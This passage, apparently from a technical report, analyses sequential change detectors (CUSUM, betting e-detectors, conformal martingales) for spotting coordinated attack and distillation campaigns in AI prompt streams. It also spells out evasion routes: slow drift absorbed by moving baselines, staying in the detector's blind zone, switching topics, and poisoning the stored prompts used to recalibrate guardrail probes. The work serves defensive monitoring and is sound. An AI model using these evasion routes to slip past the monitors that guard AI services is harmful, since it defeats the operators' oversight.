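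### Prompts from the same conversation

The calculations so far assume independent scores. But prompts from the same conversation tend to have similar scores, and this positive correlation makes false alarms more frequent.

Suppose every conversation contains five prompts, and any two scores from the same conversation have a correlation of 0.25. Five independent scores with a variance of 1 have a total variance of 5. With the correlation, the total variance is 5 + (5 × 4 × 0.25) = 10. Over a long stretch of the stream, the sum of the scores therefore varies twice as much as the threshold allows for, even if prompts from other users arrive in between. Writing v for this factor, Siegmund's approximation becomes

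( e^(−2Δb/v) + 2Δb/v − 1 ) / (2Δ²/v)

In an unchanged stream with k = 0.05 and h = 107, doubling v halves the exponent from 10.8 to 5.4. The ARL depends exponentially on it, so it falls from 10 million prompts to 87,000. The table shows the effect at a million prompts a day, along with two remedies.

| Scores | h | Average time to a false alarm | Delay for a 0.1-sigma shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 107 | 10 days | 1,960 prompts (3 minutes) |
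| Correlated, same threshold | 107 | 2 hours | 1,770 prompts (3 minutes) |
| Correlated, higher threshold | 201 | 10 days | 3,650 prompts (5 minutes) |
| One prompt per conversation | 91 | 10 days | 8,200 prompts (12 minutes) |

The usual remedy is to keep one prompt per conversation, which makes the prompts independent if the conversations are unrelated. This discards four fifths of the data in this example and can miss a conversation that turns hostile at the fourth prompt. Raising the threshold instead uses all the data, but the operator has to know the correlation, which can change. If a new product let software agents send 50 related prompts per task, v would rise from 2 to about 13.

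Simulation is more reliable than a formula when real data are correlated. *Comparative Performance Analysis of the Cumulative Sum Chart and the Shiryaev-Roberts Procedure* (2017) studies the simple case in which each observation depends on the one before. Even then, the run-length equations have no exact solution, and the paper estimates the run length by random simulation.

*Nonparametric monitoring of sunspot number observations* (2021) sets the CUSUM threshold with a block bootstrap. It resamples blocks of consecutive observations instead of single ones, to preserve the correlation between neighbours, and then adjusts the threshold until the simulated average run length (ARL) reaches the target. For prompts, the blocks would have to be longer than most conversations, and the reference set would have to be long enough to supply many blocks.

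### Daily and weekly cycles

Suppose the average score is 0.1 sigma higher at night because different users are awake. With k = 0.05, the CUSUM total climbs by 0.05 per prompt and triggers an alarm every night after about 2,000 prompts.

An operator can prevent this by subtracting a separate mean for each of the 168 hours of the week, but this needs a much larger reference set. If each mean requires 100,000 prompts, a service with a million prompts a day needs nearly three weeks of normal traffic, during which the stream may drift for other reasons. A regression that predicts the score from the hour and the day of the week together can require less data. CUSUM then adds up the residuals, the differences between actual and predicted scores. Gandy and Kvaløy tested their threshold adjustment on regression residuals and found that it worked about as well as before.

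*Context-Aware Drift Detection* (Cobb and Van Looveren, 2022) extends the idea to MMD. The operator names a context that may vary freely, such as the time of day, and the method gives weight only to comparisons between items with similar contexts. In one simulation, the new batch covered a narrower range of contexts than the reference set. Even a slight narrowing caused ordinary tests to raise far too many false alarms, while the context-aware test stayed calibrated.

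Choosing reference items that match the batch, such as those from the same hour, also worked fairly well in this simple case, but it was less sensitive to real changes. It lost its calibration when the context was a classifier's predictions over six groups of photographs. These were batch tests on simulated numbers and images, so the method would need further work before it could run after every prompt.

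The choice of context also determines which changes the detector ignores. Time of day is fairly safe, but topic is dangerous because the detector then ignores any growth in a topic, including growth caused by thousands of coordinated requests for data analysis.

### Comparing each score with what came before

Correlated conversations and daily cycles both make a score partly predictable. In June 2026 Xie proposed a general way to account for this. Xie treats each interaction as a prompt, a response and any feedback that follows, all of which can depend on earlier interactions. The detector should then look for a change in the score's conditional distribution, meaning its distribution given the past. For example, a second question about recipes is unsurprising after a first, so it adds little evidence of a change.

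One way to apply this is to predict each score from earlier ones and feed the prediction error to CUSUM. If neighbouring scores have a correlation of ρ and depend on the past only through the latest score, the error is

e_t = z_t − ρ × z_(t−1)

In an unchanged stream these errors are uncorrelated, so if the scores are normally distributed, the usual thresholds apply once the operator rescales the errors to a standard deviation of 1. But if every score rises by δ, the first error rises by δ and later ones by only (1 − ρ)δ. With ρ = 0.5, the shift after rescaling is 0.58 times its original size, which roughly triples the detection delay.

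Conditioning on the prompt can also distinguish a change in the users from a change in the model. If people start asking harder questions, average answer quality may fall even though the model answers each kind of question as well as before. The distribution of answers given the prompt has not changed, so a conditional detector would not raise an alarm.

The approach is weak against campaigns because the more heavily a prediction relies on recent prompts, the less of a lasting shift remains in the errors. As ρ approaches 1, the shift in the errors disappears. Xie presents the argument without experiments, so it is unclear how well such a predictor would work on real conversations.

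### Duplicates, launches and news

One faulty script can trigger an alarm by sending the same prompt repeatedly. With k = 0.05 and h = 107, a prompt that scores 1 triggers it after 113 copies. The operator can count each group of near-identical prompts once per hour, but this also hides the repetition that exposed the campaigns Anthropic described. It is better to remove duplicates from the embedding scores and monitor their number as a separate score.

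Product launches are easier to handle because the company knows when they happen. If the operator records every release, an analyst can check whether the estimated change point matches one. Suspending alarms for a day after each launch would be simpler but risky, because attackers may switch to a new model within that day, as they did in one of those campaigns.

News stories break without warning, and Cobb and Van Looveren mention that search engines receive surges of similar queries when they do. These surges can look much like a coordinated campaign, and an analyst may have to read a sample of the prompts to tell the two apart.

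### A changed encoder

Replacing the encoder shifts every score at once. There seems to be no published test of how this affects a CUSUM on prompts, but *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, November 2026) studies a similar problem. A guardrail probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations and flags a prompt when its score reaches a threshold. Shire and Kim set the threshold so that the probe flagged 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the underlying model and left the probe unchanged.

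In ten of 18 such tests on public models, the share of harmless prompts flagged at least doubled, and in the worst case it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. In one test the scores moved the other way, and the share of harmful prompts caught fell from 74% to 37%. The AUC never changed by more than 0.006, because it measures only whether harmful prompts score above harmless ones. Checking the AUC after each update would therefore not have revealed these changes to an operator.

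Small shifts in scores probably upset CUSUM more than they upset a probe. If an update raises normally distributed scores by 0.1 sigma, the share above a probe's 1% cut-off grows only to 1.3%. A CUSUM designed to detect shifts of that size would raise an alarm within a few minutes on a busy service, and then again every few minutes.

After a change of encoder, operators can restore calibration by re-embedding the reference set and recomputing the centroid, the covariance matrix and the threshold. In the nine tests where Shire and Kim re-scored stored harmless prompts and reset the threshold, the false-positive rate returned to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. Re-embedding requires keeping the original texts, which creates a privacy risk that storing only scores would avoid.

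The stored prompts used to set the threshold also need protection. When Shire and Kim placed ten high-scoring harmful prompts among the 1,000 stored ones, the new threshold caught at most 1.7% of harmful prompts. Recalibrating on live traffic is no safer. One method that does this caught only 21% to 32% of harmful prompts when their share of the traffic rose from 1% to 5% during the update.

### Setting a new baseline

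After a lasting but harmless change, the old reference set no longer describes normal traffic. A 0.1-sigma shift would trigger about 500 alarms a day at a service with a million prompts, so the operator has to set a new baseline (re-baselining). Xie recommends suspending the old calibration after an alarm and rebuilding it under the new conditions. In the meantime, the operator might call for human review or switch off the affected feature.

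The new reference set can begin at the estimated change point. Collecting 100,000 prompts takes less than three hours at this service, but collecting a full set of hourly means takes nearly three weeks. Until those means are ready, the operator can keep the old hourly pattern and add the average change to it. Someone should first read a sample of the new prompts, in case the change was the start of a campaign.

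A baseline that updates itself, such as the average of the past seven days, would save this work. *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) compared fixed and moving baselines in a simulation. Five software agents, each built on a small OpenAI model, exchanged answers to 50 questions, and the correct answers to ten of these changed over time. A control chart tracked one number that summarised the group's answers. It raised repeated false alarms with a fixed baseline as the agents learned new answers, but few with a baseline of the last 200 steps.

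One agent was then programmed to give a fixed false reply, eventually 75% of the time. When this change took 10 steps, it stood out clearly against the moving baseline. When it took 800 steps, the baseline moved with it and the chart stayed mostly within its limits. The slow attack also did more lasting damage to the other agents' accuracy.

Helm and colleagues prove that, for independent observations, a detector with a moving baseline can detect a sudden lasting shift only until the shift fills the baseline window. After that, the chance of an alarm returns to the ordinary false-alarm rate. They note that CUSUM has the same limit because the moving baseline removes the shift from the scores before CUSUM can add them up, leaving only the evidence that accumulates while the shift is entering the window.

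For a gradual change, the excess CUSUM measures is the daily rise times half the window length in days. With a seven-day baseline, a rise of 0.01 sigma a day gives an excess of 0.035 sigma. Keeping the excess below the tolerance, which is 0.05 here, is not enough to evade CUSUM on a busy stream, although Helm and colleagues suggest that an attacker can evade it this way. By Siegmund's formula, an excess of 0.035 cuts the ARL from 10 million prompts to about 48,000, which means more than 20 alarms a day.

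A rise of 0.001 sigma a day is much harder to notice. The average time between alarms falls only from ten days to about five, which an operator could easily mistake for poor calibration. After a year the average score has risen by 0.365 sigma, so hostile prompts make up 12% of the stream if they score three sigma above ordinary ones. The campaign is slow, however, and can send only about 150,000 prompts in its first month. A fixed reference set would expose it within about a month, but would also raise alarms for ordinary changes such as the gradual fall in writing requests.

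Helm and colleagues conjecture that no monitor can both accept all legitimate change and catch every attacker. Their proof covers only moving baselines, and most of the evidence is from simulations. They suggest running a Shewhart chart and a CUSUM side by side, because a schedule that evades one may not evade the other. An operator can also keep the original reference set and compare the moving baseline with it once a month. Slow changes accumulate in that comparison, so a person can review them and decide whether to accept them.

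## Can a detector learn what to look for while it runs?

An operator who fixes the score in advance has to guess what the next change will look like. A projection detects the expected shift quickly but can miss others, while the squared distance detects shifts in any direction, but slowly. An analyst reading the stream could do better by noticing what a few dozen odd prompts have in common and then looking for more like them.

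A detector that learns what to look for from the same prompts it tests normally loses its false-alarm guarantee, because chance variation always points in some direction. In an unchanged stream with whitened embeddings of 768 dimensions, the average of the last 100 prompts lies about √(768/100), or 2.8 standard deviations, from the centroid by chance alone. If the operator scores those 100 prompts along the line from the centroid to their average, the scores average 2.8, and a CUSUM with k = 0.5 and h = 14.3 raises a false alarm within about seven prompts. Later prompts average 0 along that line, so a detector can learn from the stream safely if it tests each direction only on prompts that arrive after it chose that direction.

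### Betting against "no change"

Zhou and colleagues enforce this rule with a betting game. Before each item arrives, a bettor (in practice, an algorithm) chooses a witness function f, which should give high values to items from after the change and low values to items from before it. The bettor can use everything seen so far in the stream to choose f. When the new item x_t arrives, the return on the bet is its witness value minus the average witness value of the m items in the calibration set:

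r_t = f_t(x_t) − ( f_t(z_1) + … + f_t(z_m) ) / m

The bettor's money is then multiplied by 1 + λr_t, where λ sets the size of the bet. If witness values lie between 0 and 1 and λ is 0.5, the multiplier is between 0.5 and 1.5, so the bettor can't go bankrupt.

Since nobody knows when the change will come, the bettor starts a new game with one unit of money at every item and keeps all the earlier games going. Every game uses the same bets, so a single number tracks the total wealth:

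M_t = (1 + M_(t−1)) × (1 + λr_t), starting from M_0 = 0, with an alarm when M_t reaches 1/α

This is the Shiryaev-Roberts rule with a betting multiplier in place of the likelihood ratio. Suppose λ is 0.5 and every return after the change is 0.4, so the multiplier is 1.2. The total is 1.2 after the first item, then 2.6, 4.4 and 6.4. It reaches 86 at the 15th item and crosses a threshold of 100 at the 16th. A threshold of 10 million would take 79 items.

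The threshold guarantees an ARL of at least 1/α for the same reason as in the Shiryaev-Roberts rule. In an unchanged stream, each bet has an expected profit of zero whatever came before, so the expected total wealth equals the money paid in, which is one unit per item. Reaching a wealth of 1/α therefore takes at least 1/α items on average.

*E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) gives the betting version of this argument. It defines an e-detector as any running total that never goes below zero and whose expected value, at any stopping time in an unchanged stream, is at most the expected number of items seen by then. The definition doesn't require independent items or a known distribution.

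An e-detector also limits the chance of an early false alarm, which an ARL guarantee alone does not. *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control* (Ramdas, 2026) shows that an e-detector with threshold b has at most a t/b chance of a false alarm in the first t items. With a threshold of 10 million and a million prompts a day, that chance is at most 10% on the first day.

The bet size, λ, acts like CUSUM's tolerance. Because wealth multiplies, a 20% gain followed by a 20% loss leaves only 96% of the money. Wealth therefore tends to grow only if the average return exceeds about λ/2 times the variance of the returns. With λ = 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2, that minimum is 0.01. If hostile prompts return 0.4 on average but make up 1% of the stream, the average return is only 0.004, which is too low. Reducing λ to 0.1 lowers the minimum to 0.002, so wealth would grow, though slowly. Zhou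 and colleagues kept λ at 0.5 and left tuning it to later work.

Researchers have also bet on learned witnesses outside prompt monitoring. *A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models* (2026) cites earlier work by Shekhar and Ramdas on sequential tests of whether two samples come from the same distribution. Zhou and colleagues note that such methods usually compare two parallel streams. Because a newly deployed system has only one, they use the calibration set as the second.

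### The cost of a finite calibration set

This substitution makes the guarantee approximate. The game is fair only if the witness's average over the calibration set equals its true average before the change, and a finite set always differs somewhat by chance. Zhou and colleagues prove that the ARL is at least 1/α in the limit as the calibration set grows. Their main conditions are:

- The items in the stream are independent of one another.
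- The calibration set consists of independent draws from the distribution before the change and is separate from the stream.
- The witness values are bounded, and the witnesses come from a class simple enough for calibration averages to be accurate for all of them at once.
- The bettor chooses each witness from earlier items in the stream and never from the calibration set.

The last condition matters because, in an extreme case, the witness could memorise the calibration set and give 0 to those items and 1 to everything else. Every return would then be 1 and every multiplier 1.5, so the total would pass 100 after nine items of an ordinary stream.

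Zhou and colleagues simulated unchanged streams with calibration sets of 10 to 1,000 items and target ARLs of up to 10,000. The actual ARL exceeded the target in every setting except the smallest set with the longest target. Based on these results, they used 30 calibration items in their experiments.

That result is less reassuring for a single operator, because each simulated stream drew its own calibration set. Suppose a fixed witness has a standard deviation of 0.22, as in one of the simulations. The average of 30 items then has a standard error of 0.04. If that average is one standard error too low, returns in an unchanged stream average 0.04 instead of zero, and the error persists because the detector reuses the same set at every step. With λ = 0.5, a random-walk approximation gives an ARL of only about 100 items for a threshold of 300, and about 330 items for a threshold of 10,000.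 Sets whose averages are too high produce extremely long runs, which raise the average over all sets, but an operator has only one set and can't tell whether its average is too high or too low.

A learned witness should be less vulnerable to this error, since the error changes whenever the witness does. In the simulations, its ARLs were much closer to the target than those of the fixed witness, which were far too long. A calibration set of 30 remains untested for the ARLs of millions that a busy service needs.

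### Conformal test martingales

A conformal test martingale, another kind of betting detector, has an exact guarantee with any number of items. It scores each new item using a method the operator chose in advance, then converts the score to a p-value, which is roughly the fraction of all scores so far that are lower. In an unchanged stream of independent items, every rank is equally likely whatever the distribution of the scores, so the p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The detector bets that they are not. *Retrain or not retrain* (2021) uses this scheme to decide when a prediction model needs retraining, and *WATCH* (2025) extends it to monitoring deployed AI systems.

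A simple bet multiplies the wealth by 1 + η(p − 0.5), with η between −2 and 2. When η = 1, a p-value of 0.9 increases the wealth by 40%. The game is fair for any betting function that averages 1 over the range from 0 to 1, a condition set out in *Inductive Conformal Martingales for Change-Point Detection* (2017).

One weakness is that items arriving after a change join the pool of earlier scores and soon look normal. *Testing For Distribution Shifts with Conditional Conformal Test Martingales* (Shaer, Bar and colleagues, 2026) shows p-values moving away from their normal average of 0.5 after a change and then drifting back. Comparing every item with a fixed reference set avoids this, but in the paper's simulations the simple version of that method raised too many false alarms, for the same reason that a small calibration set can.

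Their correction adjusts the bets to allow for the largest error the reference set is likely to contain. With n reference items and 95% confidence, the error in any p-value is at most √(ln(40)/(2n)), which is 0.25 for 30 items and 0.06 for 500. They report that the corrected test is faster than its rivals when the reference set is reasonably large, such as more than 500 items. A busy prompt stream would need more, because a shift of 0.1 sigma in normal scores moves the average p-value by only 0.028, and the allowance is larger than that until the set has about 2,300 items.

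A second weakness is that a martingale can be slow to detect a change that comes late. As in Wald's test, the value of a martingale started at the first item falls during the ordinary period and must recover before it can raise an alarm. *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (Bhattacharyya and Ramdas, 2026) proves that standard versions designed for a given ARL can have delays that grow with the square root of the ARL instead of its logarithm. For an ARL of 10 million, the square root is about 3,200 and the natural logarithm is about 16.

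Their remedy is to start a new game at every item, as Zhou and colleagues do. They simulated a shift of 1.2 sigma with detectors that limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 5%. Restarting made detection about 350 times faster for the changes that came latest in the stream.

Bhattacharyya and Ramdas also let the detector learn while keeping the exact guarantee. The detector finds which ranks have recently become more common and bets that they will stay common. It can learn only from earlier ranks, and their paper shows what goes wrong otherwise, using a score that is 0 for any item already seen and 1 for anything else. The newest item then always has the highest rank, so the bettor's wealth keeps growing even though the stream has not changed. With the same score, the bet returns zero in the game of Zhou and colleagues, because the calibration items are also new to the witness and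 score 1.

However, this method learns only which values of one chosen score have become more common. If that score is distance from the centroid, the method misses any drift that leaves the distribution of distances unchanged. The bettors in Zhou and colleagues' method can search the whole embedding for drift.

### How the bettors choose a witness

The embedding bettor first estimates when the stream changed. It tries every split of the items so far into an earlier and a later group, and picks the one with the largest distance between the groups' average embeddings, weighted to favour splits with enough items on both sides. It then trains a logistic regression, a simple classifier, to tell the later items from the earlier ones. The witness value of a new item is the classifier's estimated probability that the item belongs to the later group.

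If nothing has changed, the classifier learns chance differences that don't help with the next item, so the bettor makes no profit on average. After a real change, the classifier improves as evidence accumulates. A variant first passes each embedding through a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small neural network trained to convert it into 32 features, at most three of which are active for any item.

The concept bettor describes the change in words. A language model, GPT-4.1 mini, lists key phrases for each item, and a clustering program groups the phrases into topics. The bettor finds the topics whose frequency has changed most, and the language model turns them into yes/no questions, such as whether a review mentions the restaurant's atmosphere. The model then goes through every item, answering one question about one item at a time, so it treats the stream and the calibration set the same way.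 The classifier uses these answers as its input.

Zhou and colleagues also tested an ensemble that averages the wealth of the embedding and concept detectors, which keeps the ARL guarantee.

### Reviews, birds and clinical notes

The experiments compared these bettors with four fixed monitors, which applied the Shiryaev-Roberts rule to conformal p-values. One scored distance to the centroid. Two scored similarity to a direction defined by a pair of short texts, and one monitor's pair described the true change while the other's described an unrelated change. The fourth, the oracle, used the difference between the average embeddings before and after the change, which no operator could know in advance.

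The concept and ensemble detectors ran on 30 simulated streams per setting, compared with 100 for the others, because of the cost of the language model. The table leaves out the oracle.

| Stream | Change | Items before and after | Fastest detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews | Mentions of ambiance rise from 52% to 88% | 50 and 300 | Concepts, then ensemble |
| Bird photographs | Yellow bills rise from 17% to 64% | 50 and 300 | Ensemble, then concepts |
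| Bird photographs | White crowns rise from 30% to 95% | 50 and 300 | Ensemble, then concepts |
| Clinical notes | An update to the AI that drafts them | 100 and 150 | Ensemble and embeddings |

On the reviews, the concept bettor was only slightly slower than the oracle, and the question it learned was usually about ambiance or atmosphere. For the white crowns, it sometimes learned the opposite question, whether the bird had a dark head, which works equally well.

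The clinical notes came from a rheumatology department in the 60 days before and after the update. Each item recorded how a clinician had edited the AI's draft. The update changed the whole structure of the drafts, which may explain why embeddings did better than a few yes/no questions. The concepts still helped explain the alarm. Of the 72 concepts in use at the end of 18 streams, 46 concerned unnecessary content in the draft or its removal, and the average share of notes that matched them fell from 79% to 60%. Rheumatologists also reported less unnecessary content. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because a language model sorted the concepts into themes that Zhou and colleagues had based partly on those reports.

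The most useful result for an operator may be how poorly the written directions worked. On the reviews, the monitor whose texts named ambiance was slow, even though ambiance was what had changed. Written directions did better on yellow bills, where they were about as fast as the embedding and SAE bettors, but on white crowns and clinical notes every adaptive detector beat them. Two short texts differ in many ways besides the intended one, so the direction between their embeddings can be far from the direction of the real change, which slows any detector that projects onto it. An operator who describes an expected attack in a sentence and monitors similarity to it could have the same problem. Example prompts from an earlier attack are likely to give a better direction.

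The comparison slightly favours the adaptive detectors, because they used a fixed calibration set while the fixed monitors added each new item to their pool. In the reviews, half of that pool came from the changed stream by 65 items after the change. This can't be the main reason the written direction was slow, since the oracle used the same growing pool and was the fastest. The stream lengths bias the comparison the other way. Streams ended 150 or 300 items after the change, and a run without an alarm counted as a delay of that length, so the averages understate how slow the worst monitors were.

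The false-alarm checks were also incomplete. Zhou and colleagues ran 100 unchanged streams for each review and bird setting and found ARLs consistent with the target or longer. They didn't run the concept bettor on unchanged streams, relying instead on the classifier and betting code it shares with the others. The clinical streams all came from a single update, and each drew its 150 post-update notes from the same 190. They show how much the delay varies with the selection and order of the notes, but not how much it would vary between updates.

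### From test streams to live prompts

None of the streams contained live prompts to a general-purpose model, and all were far shorter than a day's traffic. The detectors used thresholds of a few hundred. With a million prompts a day, that could cause thousands of false alarms daily. Raising the threshold to 10 million adds little detection delay when returns are large, as the worked example showed, but it adds more when a change affects only a small share of prompts, because returns are then much smaller.

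Computation is another obstacle. The concept bettor cost a median of $2.26 per review stream, or more than half a cent per review. Running it on a million prompts a day would cost over $5,000 daily, so an operator would have to use a sample. The embedding bettor is much cheaper, but refitting a classifier to the entire history after every prompt would still be impractical. Updating the witness once an hour instead would preserve the guarantee, because each witness would still depend only on earlier prompts.

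Dependence between prompts is a more serious problem. Zhou and colleagues built their streams by drawing items at random, which removes any dependence between neighbours. Suppose instead that prompts arrive in conversations of five, and that all five prompts in a conversation give the same return, either 0.4 or −0.4 with equal probability. The average return is zero, but with λ = 0.5 the wealth in a game is multiplied by either 1.2⁵ = 2.49 or 0.8⁵ = 0.33 over a conversation. The average of these is 1.41, so expected wealth grows by 41% per conversation in an unchanged stream, whereas it would not grow if the prompts were independent.

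Han, Li and colleagues (2026) measured a similar failure in simulated forecasting data in *The Premise Is the Problem*. Each score covered 96 time steps and shared 95 of them with the next score. A conformal martingale that should raise a false alarm in at most 3 of 60 runs raised one in 58 or 59. When each score used fresh data, it raised one in 2 or 3 runs, and using only every 96th score restored the false-alarm guarantee. The equivalent for prompts would be to keep one per conversation, which would lose as much data as it does for CUSUM.

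No experiment included an adversary either. The ARL guarantee doesn't depend on what happens after a change, so an attacker can't break it by choosing unusual prompts if the calibration set is clean. But the detection delay has no such guarantee, and an attacker could lengthen it by changing topic every few hundred prompts. Each witness could then be out of date soon after the bettor learned it, and the bettor would lose money on the next topic until the classifier caught up.

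## How soon can a coordinated attack campaign be detected?

A campaign usually adds prompts to a stream that otherwise stays the same, so the detection delay depends mainly on how large its share of the traffic is. In a simple model, a share ε (epsilon) of all prompts is hostile, and hostile prompts score δ standard deviations higher on average than ordinary ones. Ordinary scores are standardised, independent and normal. Lorden's limit then gives an estimate of the delay:

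delay ≈ ln(ARL) / information per prompt

The information per prompt is the KL divergence between the distributions of the detector's observations during and before the campaign. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) uses the same formula for weekly scores.

### One campaign, three detectors

Suppose a campaign makes up 1% of traffic and scores three standard deviations above normal, and the target ARL is 10 million prompts (natural logarithm 16.1). The detection delay depends on what the operator feeds to CUSUM.

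If CUSUM adds up the scores themselves, it responds to their mean, which rises by εδ = 0.01 × 3 = 0.03. A shift of that size provides 0.03²/2 = 0.00045 units of information per prompt, so the delay is 16.1/0.00045, or about 36,000 prompts, of which about 360 are hostile. This assumes a large reference set, since with 1,000 reference prompts the standard error of the mean (0.032) is larger than the shift.

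The operator could instead record only whether each score exceeds 3. An ordinary prompt does so with probability p = 0.00135 and a hostile one with probability 0.5, so the campaign raises the overall share to q = 0.99 × 0.00135 + 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.0063. For a yes/no observation, the information is

q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln( (1 − q)/(1 − p) )

which comes to 0.0048 here. The delay is about 3,300 prompts, some 33 of them hostile. Counting works better because the campaign barely moves the mean but makes very high scores almost five times as common. However, the calculation relies on high scores being rare in ordinary traffic. If 1% of ordinary prompts exceeded the cut-off, the delay would be about 15,000 prompts.

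A third detector ignores the scores and tracks the share of prompts in each of 100 equal clusters, formed from the reference embeddings as described earlier. If the whole campaign falls into one cluster, that cluster's share rises from 1% to 1.99%, and the formula above gives 0.0038 per prompt. With 100 running totals, each must have an ARL of a billion to keep the overall ARL near 10 million, so the logarithm is 20.7 instead of 16.1. The delay is about 5,400 prompts, 54 of them hostile. This detector works only if the hostile prompts resemble one another, but they don't have to be unusual.

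The next table repeats the calculation for larger and smaller campaigns, with each detector tuned to the campaign's size. Hostile prompts are in brackets.

| Hostile share | Mean score | Scores above 3 | Cluster shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 360 (36) | 120 (12) | 120 (12) |
| 1% | 36,000 (360) | 3,300 (33) | 5,400 (54) |
| 0.1% | 3.6 million (3,600) | 195,000 (195) | 430,000 (430) |

At a million prompts a day, the 1% campaign would trigger an alarm after 52 minutes, 5 minutes or 8 minutes. If the campaign's share falls to 0.1%, the mean detector takes 100 times as long to raise an alarm, and the campaign gets ten times as many prompts through in that time. This makes slow campaigns harder to detect, even before a moving baseline absorbs any of the change.

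Varied campaigns are also harder to detect. If the 1% campaign spreads evenly over ten clusters, the cluster detector needs about 520,000 prompts. If hostile prompts score only one sigma above normal, counting scores above 3 takes about a million prompts, while the mean detector takes 320,000. No single detector is best for every campaign, so an operator has good reason to run all three.

For weak signals, Siegmund's approximation again gives shorter delays than Lorden's limit. For the mean detector at 1%, it gives about 16,500 prompts, less than half the figure in the table. The other delays would also shrink, though by less, and the order at 1% would stay the same. An operator who knew both ε and δ could use the exact log-likelihood ratio of each score, which would reduce the delay to about 1,700 prompts by Lorden's limit.

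### The blind zone

These delays assume a tolerance that fits the campaign. The CUSUM total tends to rise only if the shift in the mean exceeds k:

εδ > k, or ε > k/δ

With k = 0.5 and δ = 3, evidence of a campaign accumulates only if the campaign exceeds a sixth of all traffic. Reducing k to 0.05 lowers this limit to 1.7%, which is still too high for the 1% campaign. To detect that campaign efficiently, k should be 0.015.

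In the blind zone, the CUSUM total can still reach the threshold by chance, and hostile prompts make this more likely. A random-walk approximation gives an average delay of several hundred thousand prompts for k = 0.5 and about 65,000 for k = 0.05, with both thresholds set for an ARL of 10 million. Counting detectors also have a blind zone. If a detector counts scores above 3 and is tuned for a campaign that makes up 1% of prompts, its total stops rising on average when the hostile share falls below about 0.4%.

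### Splitting the stream

Since dilution causes the delay, an operator can split the stream into smaller ones and look for one where the campaign is more concentrated. The stream can be split by account, network (such as a block of internet addresses), topic or group of near-identical prompts.

If the 1% campaign comes through one network that carries 2% of all traffic, half of that network's prompts are hostile and the network's mean score rises by 1.5. A CUSUM run on that network alone detects the campaign after about 14 of the network's prompts. These arrive within about 720 prompts of the whole stream, compared with the 36,000 that the mean detector needed on the undivided stream.

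Splitting can also multiply false alarms. In the cluster detector, every prompt counts for or against each of the 100 clusters, so it changes all 100 totals. If each total has an ARL of 10 million prompts and their false alarms come at different times, the detector raises a false alarm about every 100,000 prompts. In general, m totals can cut the pooled ARL by a factor of up to m, but the reduction is smaller when they tend to raise false alarms together.

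Restoring the pooled ARL adds little delay. Each total needs an ARL m times as long, which adds only ln m to the numerator of the formula. With 100 clusters, that is 4.6, and the delay rises from 4,200 prompts to 5,400. Even a million totals would add only 13.8 to the original 16.1. If each prompt updates only one total, as when the operator splits by network, the pooled ARL hardly changes when measured in prompts across the whole service.

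Running a separate detector on each account works well against accounts that send only conspicuous prompts. With δ = 3, the formula gives a detection delay of about four prompts. If hostile prompts score only 0.3 sigma high, the delay is about 360 prompts, and many accounts never send that many. An ordinary user who always writes in Finnish or asks only about tax law may also score high on every prompt, so the detector has to compare each account with its own history, which a new account doesn't have.

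### Which streams have changed?

When thousands of detectors run in parallel, an alarm produces a list of suspect accounts. The usual measure of error in that list is the false discovery rate (FDR), the expected share of reported streams that haven't changed. *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* (Dandapanthula and Ramdas, 2025) shows that no detector with a finite ARL can keep the FDR below 100% in every situation. If no stream has changed, every stream reported at the first alarm is a false discovery, however long the operator waited.

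They therefore divide the FDR by the expected monitoring time and keep that ratio at or below a chosen level α. If every account produces one score per hour and α is 1/2,400, the average time to a first false alarm is at least 2,400 hours, or 100 days. If the operator reads a report after 240 hours on average, its FDR is at most 10%.

The procedure gives each of K accounts an e-detector and ranks the accounts by its value, which measures the evidence that the account has changed. It then reports the top j accounts, where j is the largest number for which each of them has a value of at least K/(jα). With 10,000 accounts, an account that changes alone needs a value of 24 million to be reported, but if 100 accounts change together, each needs only 240,000. This suits campaigns, since accounts with too little evidence to be reported individually can still be reported as a group.

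The guarantee allows accounts to depend on one another, provided each e-detector stays valid given the data from all of them. That condition is hard to meet when a news story changes what thousands of users write about at once. In simulations on non-text data, the procedure found more changed streams, and sooner, than a CUSUM adjusted for elapsed time. Detectors that only had to signal that something had changed could be faster still.

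### Simulated campaigns in recorded prompts

The tests closest to a live campaign concern distillation, in which someone collects a model's answers to train another model. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, mixed distillation prompts with ordinary ones from public datasets and used maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) to compare windows of 1,500 prompts with a reference set. Across 14 combinations of attack and ordinary data, the detector caught 59% of windows in which 5% of the prompts were hostile, 94% at 10% and all of them at 25% or more. It flagged 0.3% of ordinary windows, which would mean about two false alarms a day for a service receiving a million prompts daily.

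Ordinary windows in that test were random samples from one pool, and real traffic is less even. Khilar ran a version of the same test on whole weeks of prompts from WildChat, a record of conversations with general-purpose chatbots. The threshold was meant to give false alarms in 1% of weeks but gave them in 11.6%. A different test, which looks for a shift in the whole week's traffic, gave false alarms in 4.1% of weeks and caught 71% of simulated campaigns built from a collection of maths problems.

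Khilar's own monitor compares a summary of each account's prompt embeddings with the previous four weeks of traffic and finds a group of accounts that have shifted in the same direction. It then compares the most suspicious group with the most suspicious groups of earlier weeks. The simulated campaigns used 50 accounts, each about as active as an ordinary user. On 17 weeks that Khilar had set aside until the design was final, the monitor detected simple campaigns in 86% to 100% of weeks, with false alarms in about 2%. Tests of single accounts, which Khilar ran only on the earlier weeks, detected almost no campaigns.

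The success depends on the streams being small. The 50 accounts made up 14% to 50% of the accounts in each window, but among 100,000 accounts they would be 0.05%. At shares of 2.5% or less, no detector in the study combined an acceptable false-alarm rate with useful power. Campaigns that started slowly or resembled ordinary use were also much harder to detect. However, campaigns that escaped every detector gave a small student model at most 42% of the improvement that an easily detected campaign gave it.

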